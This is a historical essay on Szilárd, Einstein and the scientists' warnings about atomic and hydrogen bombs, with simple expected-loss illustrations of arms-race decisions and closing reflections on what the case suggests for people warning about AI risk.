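Wigner, a recent citizen, responded to Briggs's decision with a very polite letter offering to work for the government on any defence matter except uranium. He was back on the project by 1942 and brought the bottle of Chianti that the Chicago scientists shared after the reactor ran. The letter and the wine show that he was impatient with the government and pleased by the result, but both date from the war and don't establish what he thought after Hiroshima.

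Teller told the story of the letter as a joke. In the Academy of Achievement's *Edward Teller*, he recalls that Szilárd could do anything except drive a car, and describes his own "essential role as Szilard's chauffeur". He expresses no regret there about the letter. Teller was the source of Benford's argument that centrifuges could have produced a bomb sooner, which suggests that he thought the bomb had come too late. He was less sure about its use. In July 1945 he saw some value in using it as a warning, but he asked Oppenheimer whether he could circulate Szilárd's petition at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer refused.

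### What each regret implies

Einstein regretted acting on a belief about Germany that proved wrong, but his decision could still have been reasonable given what was known in 1939. Suppose *p* is the chance of a German bomb during the war, *H* the harm that an American bomb would then prevent, and *C* the harm done by nuclear weapons arriving years earlier. Helping to start the American work was reasonable if *p* × *H* was greater than *C*. If *p* turns out to be zero, only the harm is left, which anyone would regret. But if the best estimate in 1939 was one in ten, signing was reasonable as long as *H* was more than ten times *C*. The letter's small influence on the American project doesn't change this comparison, because a smaller influence reduces the letter's benefit and harm in the same proportion.

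Einstein was also partly right, since Germany did have a uranium programme in 1939. He was wrong only about its chance of success. The letter did not ask Roosevelt to find out what Germany was doing, but a single inquiry in 1940 would not have been enough, because it would have revealed a real programme and probably strengthened the case for an American one.

Szilárd mainly regretted the bombing of cities, on which he had misjudged the United States. He told the 1960 interviewer that before the war he had believed the American government was, up to a point, guided by morality more than other governments were. He had some reason to believe this, since in 1939 Roosevelt had appealed to the countries at war not to bomb inhabited cities. The American fire-bombing of Japan disturbed him, and Hiroshima ended what he now called an illusion. Einstein made a similar remark to von Laue about distrusting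 all governments. Someone who warns a government about an enemy's weapon has to consider what that government would do with the weapon, including after the enemy is beaten.

The arms race is a more serious objection to the letter, because it did not depend on any mistake about Germany. If an American bomb was likely to frighten the Soviet Union into building one, the race would have followed even if Germany had been racing hard, so it belonged in *C* from the start. Einstein claimed in 1952 that he had known the danger to mankind when he signed, so he may have counted it, but he had only weeks to think about it.

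Szilárd blamed the arms race on the bombing, not the letter. He thought that if the United States had waited until after the war to demonstrate the bomb, it could probably have got rid of atomic weapons, provided it really wanted to. This seems optimistic, because Stalin would have had to agree, and Szilárd said that the Soviet Union had no choice but to hurry once the United States had a monopoly. He also estimated that the bombing delayed the hydrogen bomb by five years, because many physicists gave up weapons work after Hiroshima.

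Regret about lost time leads to the opposite advice, to press harder and sooner. That advice makes sense given what was known in 1940, when Germany had conquered France and might have been ahead. Given what we now know about the German programme, the slow start did not help Hitler. Benford argues that an earlier American bomb might have shortened the war, but Szilárd did not give that as his reason for wanting one.

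## Is warning about an enemy's weapon different from warning about a technology's own danger?

Einstein's letter warned Roosevelt that an enemy might acquire an atomic bomb first. The physicists could instead have warned him that the technology was itself a danger, because atomic bombs might leave every country less safe, including whichever built them first. Physicists did give warnings closer to this in 1942, 1945 and 1949, but none stopped a weapons programme.

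In theory the two warnings should have opposite effects. A leader who learns that an enemy may get a bomb has a reason to get one too, if only to make the counter-threat that Frisch and Peierls proposed, while one who learns that a bomb would ruin its owner has a reason to leave it alone and to tell the enemy the same thing. The 1939 physicists wanted to keep their knowledge from Germany, but people who believe that a technology endangers everyone benefit from convincing their rivals. In practice, though, a government usually has to consider both dangers.

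### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government must choose between building a dangerous technology and holding off. Let *q* be the chance that a rival builds it first if the government holds off, and *r* the chance that building it ruins the government's own country. Assume that either outcome would be a total loss, scored as 100, and that building would certainly prevent the rival from getting there first. Let *C* be the other losses from building, such as the money spent, on the same scale. The expected loss is then 100*q* from holding off and 100*r* + *C* from building, so building looks better when 100*q* is greater than 100*r* + *C*.

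The table gives the better choice when *C* is 5.

| Chance that building ruins us too | Cost of building | Rival's chance 0.3 (holding off costs 30) | Rival's chance 0.8 (holding off costs 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 5 | Build | Build |
| *r* = 0.5 | 55 | Hold off | Build |

A government that sees no danger in the technology builds whenever it puts the rival's chance of success above 5 percent. One that sees a 50 percent chance of the technology ruining it waits until the rival's chance passes 55 percent, then builds because waiting looks even worse. Belief in the danger therefore restrains a government only while its fear of the rival stays low enough, unless it puts the chance of ruin at 95 percent or more. At that point, building never looks better than waiting, however likely the rival is to succeed.

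The assumptions matter as much as the numbers. A rival's success may be bad without being a total loss, which makes waiting less harmful. Building may also frighten the rival into starting, so *q* depends partly on what the government does. The rival can do the same calculation. If both governments put *r* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.8, both will build, although both would be better off if neither did. A treaty that each side can verify would help by lowering *q* for both.

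### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley to discuss the design of the bomb, and Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made enough of them fuse, the heat might set off fusion in the surrounding air, and so on around the world. This danger did not depend on who owned the bomb, since an American bomb that ignited the atmosphere would have killed Americans as well as Germans.

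Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see Compton, who drove him to a lake in Michigan to talk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group, remembered it as 1942. According to the magazine, Oppenheimer and Compton decided that they had to continue because German scientists might be working on a bomb, and that they would try to estimate the risk as they went.

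Bethe did a first estimate. In an interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and persuading Teller very quickly. Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, then worked through the problem in detail, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a secret report on it. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the calculation, in which the fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat.

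- To estimate the heating, they assumed that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about a tenth of the energy of one uranium fission. They took the size of a nitrogen nucleus as its target area and corrected for the electrical repulsion that keeps two nuclei apart at low energies.
- To estimate the loss, they followed the energy from the nuclei to the electrons around them. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the surrounding air and carry the energy away.

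The loss was greater than the heating at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of loss to heating the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, but they thought only bombs far more powerful than those then planned could heat the air enough to make this a concern.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first atomic test in July 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured it in the early 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. The bomb-makers were therefore right that the test would not ignite the atmosphere, but at the time they were relying on theory.

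A much-quoted figure for the risk of igniting the atmosphere has no known calculation behind it. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. He asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe also maintained that Buck had misunderstood Compton, but Kent doubts this because Compton never corrected her.

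In the same interview, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he meant this, he thought a German victory would be less than a total loss, and the danger should have weighed heavily with him. But he and Oppenheimer did not stop work while they waited for an answer. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton used the worry as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb work a separate laboratory, so the alarm may have helped the project.

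*Are you really in a race?* lists the same fear among three reasons for the Nazi decision against a bomb, saying that Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. Speer did write in his memoirs that Heisenberg gave him no clear answer and that Hitler disliked the prospect of turning the earth into "a glowing star". But the army and Speer based their decisions on time and cost, and Nautilus also rejects the claim that this fear restrained Germany.

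The ignition scare is unusual because physicists could answer it with a calculation. Within weeks Bethe had cut his estimate of *r* almost to zero, leaving nothing to weigh against the fear of Germany. Bethe (1946) still wrote that public concern about a chain reaction in the air or the sea was "very well taken" and needed careful study, but by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense".

### The Chicago warnings of 1945

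Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilárd, tried to persuade the government that atomic bombs would start an arms race, a claim no calculation could settle. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, argued that none of the obvious methods would keep the United States safe. Secrecy would last only a few years because other countries already knew the basic physics. The Soviet Union was bound to have uranium somewhere. A larger stockpile would not help either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in American cities beforehand.

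The Franck Report estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy more than 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, the only protection it could suggest was to scatter the country's industries and the people in its big cities. It expected a nuclear arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, so this forecast was much more accurate than Groves's.

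The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and offering to give it up if other countries would accept controls. Inspectors could ration uranium ore, or account for every pound after it left the mine.

The Franck Report has a second argument, for readers who thought such an agreement impossible. In that case, Franck and his colleagues wrote, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead. A new stage of production could give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and its rivals would join the race late and without knowing for certain that a bomb worked. This was a sensible way to approach officials who cared about military advantage. But it added a case for staying ahead of an enemy to a warning about a danger to all countries, and an official could accept that case while ignoring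 the warning.

Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering memorandum that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken the report's effect. Four days later a panel consisting of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, decided that the United States should use it on Japan without warning. Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither group seriously considered the proposals for international control.

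Szilárd then petitioned Truman directly. The petition, dated 17 July, the day after the first test, had 70 signatures, including Wigner's. Szilárd wrote that the scientists had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had "averted" this danger. He warned that if rival powers held such bombs without controls, all cities would be in danger of "sudden annihilation", and he argued that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint". His first draft had ruled out using the bomb altogether, but the petition would have allowed it if Japan refused published surrender terms.

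The petition never reached Truman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went from Szilárd to Compton, Groves's deputy, and then Groves, who did not send it to the War Department until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. At Oak Ridge, the military stopped people from signing on the grounds that the petition revealed that a usable bomb existed. Few signers kept working in weapons research after the war, because many could not get clearance and others no longer wanted to.

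The petition's failure therefore shows little about how persuasive it was. The Franck Report is a better test, since officials and their advisers did receive it. But the bomb was nearly finished, so they were not deciding whether to build it. They had to weigh an arms race some years away against the war with Japan. They also did not all see the danger in the same way. Byrnes saw American possession of the bomb as an advantage and had told Szilárd that it would make the Soviet Union "more manageable", while Szilárd saw it as the start of a common danger.

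### The hydrogen bomb

The government consulted scientists before its next decision. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, began reviewing its whole programme. It asked its scientific advisers whether it should make an all-out effort to build a "super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would ignite the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Truman received a memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, stating that such a weapon would obliterate 100 or more square miles.

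The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, gave the hydrogen bomb, or "super", a better than even chance of success within five years. All eight members present opposed the crash programme. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger without limit, so they thought the weapon's only purpose would be to kill civilians on a vast scale. Six of them, including Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They also feared that the radioactivity from a few explosions would harm the whole world.

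To the objection that the Russians might build a super, they replied that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians ever used one, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the illustration, they argued that a rival's success would be much less than a total loss.

The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to ask other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. This proposal dealt with *q* because a pledge might make a Soviet super less likely, and detection would give the United States some warning if the pledge failed. In 1945 Fermi had been on the panel that saw no alternative to using the atomic bomb on Japan.

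The committee still supported atomic weapons, and the same report asked for studies of faster production of bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Its members could recommend doing without the super partly because they were counting on the atomic bomb to deter the Soviet Union.

Truman overruled the committee, which had warned of what the hydrogen bomb could do to mankind, citing the threat a rival might pose to the United States. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), issued on 31 January 1950, announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, so that the country could defend itself against "any possible aggressor". According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. The Radiochemistry Society reports that he asked his advisers only one question,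 "Can the Soviets do this?" The story may be too neat, but it agrees with the reason he gave in public.

The United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The committee had wrongly doubted that the Soviet Union would manage this within a decade, though nobody knows how the Soviet government would have replied to the pledge. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the illustration. Truman's advisers believed in the danger to some extent, but the Soviet atomic test of 1949 had raised their estimate of the rival's chances, and the United States went on to build the bomb.

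### A ban that may have advertised the weapon

The story of Ishii Shiro suggests that learning a technology is dangerous can make a government more willing to build it, whereas in the illustration it can only make a government less willing. Ishii was the Japanese army doctor who led Unit 731, which developed germ weapons and tested them on prisoners. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, he noticed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned chemical and germ warfare, and concluded that a weapon the whole world wanted to outlaw must be worth having.

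The dates fit this account. Governments signed the Protocol in June 1925, it came into force in February 1928, and that spring Ishii began a long foreign tour, collecting research on germ warfare. The Protocol also did not bar his work. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it prohibited using these weapons but not acquiring or stockpiling them. According to the editorial *Chemical and biological weapons*, Japan refused to ratify it until after the Second World War.

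However, the dates don't show what Ishii was thinking, and a campaigning organisation's summary is weak evidence of his private motives. According to the same summary, he told his superiors that bacteria would be cheaper to produce than ordinary weapons, which would have been reason enough without the ban. The historian Sheldon Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, places the Japanese programmes in a context of militarism, racist nationalism and powerful secret societies in the armed forces. Interest in germ warfare was also not limited to Ishii, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* dates a formal Soviet programme to as early as 1925. The ban may well have caught Ishii's attention, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason Japan had a germ-warfare programme.

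The mechanism is plausible even if the story about Ishii is not quite right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it an attention hazard, the risk that comes from drawing attention to an idea that is already known. Someone who wants to do harm cannot look into every possible method, so when experts or governments single one out as especially terrible, they tell that person where to look. The diplomats in Geneva did not disclose how to grow or spread bacteria, but they revealed that many governments took germ weapons seriously. Szilárd ran a similar risk in 1939 when he asked Joliot for secrecy.

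The kind of danger a warning describes therefore matters. Nobody could want a bomb that burned the whole atmosphere, because it would kill its owner too. A germ weapon is also dangerous to its owner, but an army can hope to aim it at someone else. An ambitious officer may therefore hear a warning about its horrors as a description of its power. The Franck Report and the 1949 report had the same weakness. They described enormous destruction, and a listener who feared an enemy could easily imagine that enemy causing it.

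A ban can also fail because a government does not believe that its rivals will obey. *Are you really in a race?* gives the example of the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while assuming that the United States would cheat. At least partly for that reason, the Soviet Union then cheated and ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. Zanders nevertheless credits the 1925 Protocol with laying the foundations for the later bans on chemical and biological weapons. Even if the Protocol did attract Ishii, that alone would not make it a mistake.

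### Where the warnings about AI fit

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns almost entirely about the technology's own danger. Asked on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if people build it any time soon with anything like present methods and understanding. In effect, Soares puts *r* near 1 for every builder. If he is right, building superhuman AI before a rival gains nothing, because it would kill the winner too.

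The best-known short warning about AI is a sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and names no enemy. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies kept building more powerful systems. Two months earlier, many researchers had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

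The illustration offers one explanation, that each company may believe in the danger but expect its competitors to carry on. It leaves out the benefits of building. Malo Bourgon, Soares's colleague, told Clearer Thinking that he could not know the company leaders' motives. He noted that many of them had written, long before they were rich, that AI would be enormously good for humanity, and that a cynic might suspect them of wanting to control it. Either motive would make building more attractive, even without a rival.

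Other writers combine the two warnings. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that the United States must not let China build it first. He argued that a comfortable lead would give Americans time to make the technology safe. The Franck Report's second argument also valued a lead, as protection in case there was no agreement.

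In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield worries about this combination. He expects that people who fear AI may one day support a crash programme because they think a careless or malicious opponent has more than a 10 percent chance of getting there first. With *q* at 0.1 and *C* at 5, building looks better only if *r* is below 0.05. So these people would have to believe their own project was almost safe, despite fearing the technology in general.

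They might have grounds for this if they were more careful than their opponent. A government that put *r* at 0.1 for its own project and *q* at 0.3 would build, because its expected loss would be 15 from building and 30 from holding off. But a race leaves less time for testing, so hurrying can raise *r*. If *r* rose to 0.5, the expected loss from building would be 55, and the government should have held off.

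## Is Szilárd a model or a cautionary tale for people worried about AI?

In 1939 Szilárd warned about a German bomb, and in 1945 he warned about an arms race. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered a process that could sustain one. Some people who worry about AI admire him for seeing so far ahead. Others think his career shows how little say scientists have over a technology once a government wants it.

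### Rutherford's mistake

People worried about AI most often tell the story of September 1933, when Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" and Szilárd thought of the chain reaction about a day later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that advanced AI was centuries away. Russell replied that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough may be only hours. He added that the story does not prove that AI will end the world, but that nobody needs proof to take the danger seriously. In his book *Human Compatible*, he draws the moral that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy" (quoted on Human Journey's page of the same name).

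Russell makes the same case without Szilárd in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from the book. He argues that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, cited Rutherford on his blog Slate Star Codex as a warning against extreme confidence. He argued that someone who is 99.9999 percent sure that superintelligence will not arrive within a century should be able to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions and be wrong at most once. Experts have not been that reliable. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that man would not fly for fifty years, and two years later they flew.

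These versions give Szilárd too much credit. Alexander says Szilárd worked out in less than a day how to produce nuclear power, and the NZ Herald, reporting Russell's argument, also says he worked out "how to do it". He had only the general idea. Wellerstein describes the patent that followed on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In its main example, carbon absorbs two neutrons bound together and gives off a single neutron, which beryllium absorbs, giving off another bound pair. The number of particles never grows, and nobody had observed a bound pair. Szilárd also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two. That reaction could multiply neutrons, but by Wellerstein's calculation it uses up energy instead of releasing it.

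One reader objected that the idea was hardly eccentric, because Rutherford had proposed bound neutrons in 1920. Wellerstein replied that seeking a patent on a process that needed them was still odd. He concludes that physicists in 1934 had good reason to ignore Szilárd, and notes that historians dispute exactly when Szilárd had the idea. The working version took another five years and required the discovery of fission in Berlin, which Szilárd had not predicted. Russell's reply to Brooks still holds, because five years is far less than centuries.

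Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prefers the story of Szilárd and Fermi in 1939. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he says that people who chase a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail in practice, unless they have underestimated the chance. His example of an underestimate is Fermi's "remote possibility", which Fermi put at ten percent. Yudkowsky asks what could have justified giving the opposite outcome 90 percent.

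He has a point about the neutrons, since Szilárd's reason for expecting them was simple and Fermi could have applied it too. Fermi's doubts about a bomb were more reasonable. Uranium-235 is the only isotope found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and it has lasted since the Earth formed because its half-life is 700 million years. If it decayed much faster, physicists could still have discovered fission and its neutrons, but would have had no natural material for a bomb. Fermi could not know in advance that the world contained a suitable isotope. Even so, a ten percent chance was enough to justify Szilárd's precautions.

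### Katja Grace's study

MIRI had a reason to like the flattering version of Szilárd's life, because its researchers were working on a danger that most experts dismissed. It asked Katja Grace to check whether he had predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and whether the case held lessons for advanced AI. Her 72-page report, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), draws on documents from the time, later histories and two interviews, one of them with Wellerstein. MIRI warned that nobody had independently vetted her findings. The table compares her conclusions with the rest of the evidence.

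| Subject | Grace's conclusion | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | He foresaw a chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and its possible importance in the war with Germany | Right about the physics, though the war with Germany ended before there was a bomb |
| Secret patent | It neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military | Well supported |
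| Campaign for secrecy | More successful, until Joliot published and so caused several powers to start weapons programmes | Too strong about Joliot, whose paper prompted some approaches to governments but not all of them |
| Effect on Germany | He probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference | Plausible, mainly because of the secret graphite measurement |
| Letter to Roosevelt | It led to the Uranium Committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration | Well supported, apart from a small head start on reactors |

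Szilárd was a good forecaster, but only his secrecy campaign seems to have reduced the risk at all, and it mainly affected a German project that was failing anyway. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein called the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking about secrecy and created institutions that lasted. He credited the patent only with keeping Szilárd interested in the subject until fission was discovered.

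MIRI's five published conclusions are about Szilárd and do not mention AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace also worked on, made the connection in 2016. Sceptics had suggested that work on AI safety has several features that successful efforts to prevent a disaster rarely share:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Highly respected scientists are not very concerned.
- The prediction is complicated.
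- The response would be of little use if the prediction were wrong.
- There is one attempt, with little feedback along the way.
- Work begins fifteen years or more before the expected event.

AI Impacts wanted to know whether efforts like Szilárd's usually fail or whether people rarely make them. It rated his patent a reasonably good match for efforts to reduce AI risk, because other physicists took little interest for at least five years and Szilárd could not learn much from trial and error. The bomb came only eleven years after he applied for the patent, but AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected it to take fifteen or more. The secrecy campaign was a better match in one respect, since hiding results does little except slow other countries down, whereas the 1939 letter asked for research money, which has wider uses.

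Szilárd's case gives the sceptics some support, because his earliest efforts met the most indifference and achieved the least. But one man's record cannot show how often such efforts succeed, and AI Impacts chose him because his prediction came true. Wellerstein, who calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary", wondered whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be right. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases of people who foresaw a problem many years ahead and did something useful about it, he mentioned the many people who in 1945 predicted war with nuclear rockets and did little about it except invest in the technology.

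The comparison also fits AI less well than it did in 2016. The heads of the leading AI companies have since signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so it is hard to claim that respected experts are unconcerned.

### The argument that only decision-makers decide

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, examines what happened when atomic scientists tried to influence policy. Langosco (2022), reviewing it in *Linkpost*, quotes its main conclusion, that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". On this view, prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough.

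Their strongest example is Niels Bohr, who had far more prestige than Szilárd. In 1944 he proposed that Britain and the United States tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished, hoping to prevent an arms race after the war. Churchill rejected the idea at once. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed and expected Churchill to come round. The following month Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park and agreed to keep the bomb secret, to continue developing it after the war, and to have Bohr watched. Ord thinks Bohr's plan would have had little downside, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

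Lerangis's Palladium article *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* traces Szilárd's hopes of influence back to the 1920s. In Berlin he imagined a "Bund", an order of gifted young people who would live on very little, think independently and in time guide the state. He believed that political problems were less deep than scientific ones and that scientists could solve them by open discussion. In 1939 he wanted Roosevelt to appoint a go-between, and Lerangis thinks he had himself in mind for the role. Roosevelt instead set up Briggs's committee, and its Army member told Szilárd that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good.

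Lerangis contrasts Szilárd with Vannevar Bush. Before asking Roosevelt for a new research agency in 1940, Bush won over people in the armed forces, Congress and the White House, above all the president's adviser Harry Hopkins. He later admitted that critics had been right to call the agency's creation "an end run, a grab". Once in charge, he insisted on official channels. His deputy, Conant, cut short a scientist in England who urged faster work on fission, because the complaint came "out of channels". According to Lerangis, Bush ignored an unofficial copy of the British report and went to Roosevelt only when the official one arrived. But Bush was sifting many proposals, all presented as vital to the war, and Lerangis grants that he had to be sceptical.

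Langosco, an AI researcher, accepts a weaker version of the conclusion, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved well. He is sympathetic to the stronger version but not fully convinced. He applies the conclusion to AI researchers at the leading companies, many of whom worry about catastrophe. Their concern will have little effect, he says, unless some of them can decide whether to train a model with a hundred times more computing power.

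Several people also changed policy on the bomb without holding power. Frisch and Peierls were officially enemy aliens when they persuaded the British government to look into a bomb. Oliphant had no standing in Washington, and Szilárd later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Ord lists Szilárd, Oliphant and more than a dozen others whose actions may have changed when the bomb was built, in some cases by a year or more, or how governments used it. He warns that such a list favours people who turned out to matter, and is a poor guide to how much influence a determined person can expect to have.

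Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant succeeded in urging governments to build a weapon when those governments were trying to win a war, whereas Bohr wanted two leaders to give up an advantage. Scientists have sometimes won restraint too. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed on limits for early gene-splicing experiments, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But neither agreement required a government to forgo a decisive weapon during a war.

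### The decisions of 1945

In the spring of 1945 Szilárd tried to reach the president again. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt in March, and Szilárd asked Eleanor Roosevelt to help get a memorandum to her husband. The president died on 12 April, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015) finds no evidence that he had read it. Szilárd then got a White House appointment through people he found in Kansas City who knew Truman, but Truman's staff sent him on to Byrnes in South Carolina.

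Besides urging restraint, Szilárd told Byrnes that a group of scientists should advise the Cabinet directly on atomic weapons, arguing that only they understood the subject well enough. Byrnes thought this undesirable. He later wrote that Szilárd's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him.

Szilárd's failure supports Burja and Lerangis less strongly than it seems to. He had foresight, persistence and an introduction to Byrnes, and he did not change the outcome. But the officials did consult a panel of four scientists, which recommended direct military use of the bomb. Szilárd had argued his case to one of them, Oppenheimer, in Washington that May and failed to convince him. Even with a seat on the panel, he would have been outvoted.

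Bush is a better test, because he had the official power that Szilárd lacked. Wellerstein told Grace that Bush pressed Stimson during the war to accept international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. In September 1945 Bush wrote to Truman that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". He argued that keeping scientific results secret would not help, because Soviet spies would learn them anyway while most American scientists would not. Even some military men favoured international control at first, but the idea lost support as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

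Bush had more influence over the creation of the bomb than any other scientist, and he still could not get the policy he wanted. The final decision was Truman's, but even Truman could not have established international control without Stalin. Since nobody had enough power to do it alone, it seems more useful to say that the scientists were attempting something very hard than that they lacked power.

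### After the war

Szilárd was more effective once he could speak in public. The Army wanted to keep control of atomic energy, and he campaigned for civilian control in the press and in Congress. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which handed the programme to a civilian commission. Palladium reports that Groves was so angry that he suspected Szilárd of writing it. The suspicion shows how much Groves disliked him. Szilárd shares the credit for the Act with the many other scientists who lobbied for civilian control.

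Civilian control did not lead to restraint. In 1950 Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb over the objections of the commission's scientific advisers, although they had the kind of official role that Szilárd had wanted for scientists advising the Cabinet.

Szilárd also helped build the scientists' movement. The Emergency Committee that Einstein chaired was Szilárd's idea, and he helped draft the letter in which Einstein asked for a million dollars to educate the public. Palladium also credits him with helping to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from East and West discussed disarmament. This is generous, since Eugene Rabinowitch and Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin*, and Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did most to start Pugwash, though Szilárd was an active participant. Ord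 counts the *Bulletin* as a major legacy of the atomic scientists as a group.

In his last years Szilárd corresponded with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. They met in New York in October 1960, and Szilárd suggested a direct line between Moscow and Washington to reduce the risk of an accidental war. The two governments set one up in 1963. Others also proposed it, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given the governments a much stronger reason than his advice.

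Szilárd's most clearly individual achievement is the Council for a Livable World, which he founded in 1962. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton, traces it to Szilárd's proposal ten years earlier for a peace lobby modelled on those of industry and the unions. Szilárd had decided that neither reason nor campaign contributions would work alone, but that "the sweet voice of reason" might succeed if backed by substantial contributions. The Council still raises money for candidates who support arms control. Its sister organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls it one of the first political action groups in the field, but names no treaty or vote that the Council changed.

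The Council shows that Szilárd had changed his mind about politics. In 1945 he expected Byrnes to listen to him because he was right, but by 1962 he was offering politicians something they needed.

### Foresight, timing and influence

Szilárd's early start gave him less of a lead than the story about Rutherford suggests, because others thought of the chain reaction soon after they heard about fission. But it did leave him ready to act. Although he had been wrong about beryllium, he had already worked out what a chain reaction would mean, so he began asking for secrecy while Fermi still thought the danger remote. People who prepare for dangerous AI can hope for the same benefit, even if much of their early technical work turns out to be wrong.

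Szilárd also had little leverage at two of the times he was right. In 1935 he had no evidence to show the War Office, and by the summer of 1945 the government had almost finished a bomb. In between, the project badly needed its scientists. Szilárd already saw the danger in September 1942, when he wrote that the bomb might bring disaster even if America were to build it first and win the war "but lose the peace that will follow". There is no sign that he or his colleagues asked for a say over its use in return for their work. Asking might not have helped, since most of them thought they were racing Hitler, and Groves later considered having Szilárd locked up. But they had more bargaining power in 1942 than in 1945.

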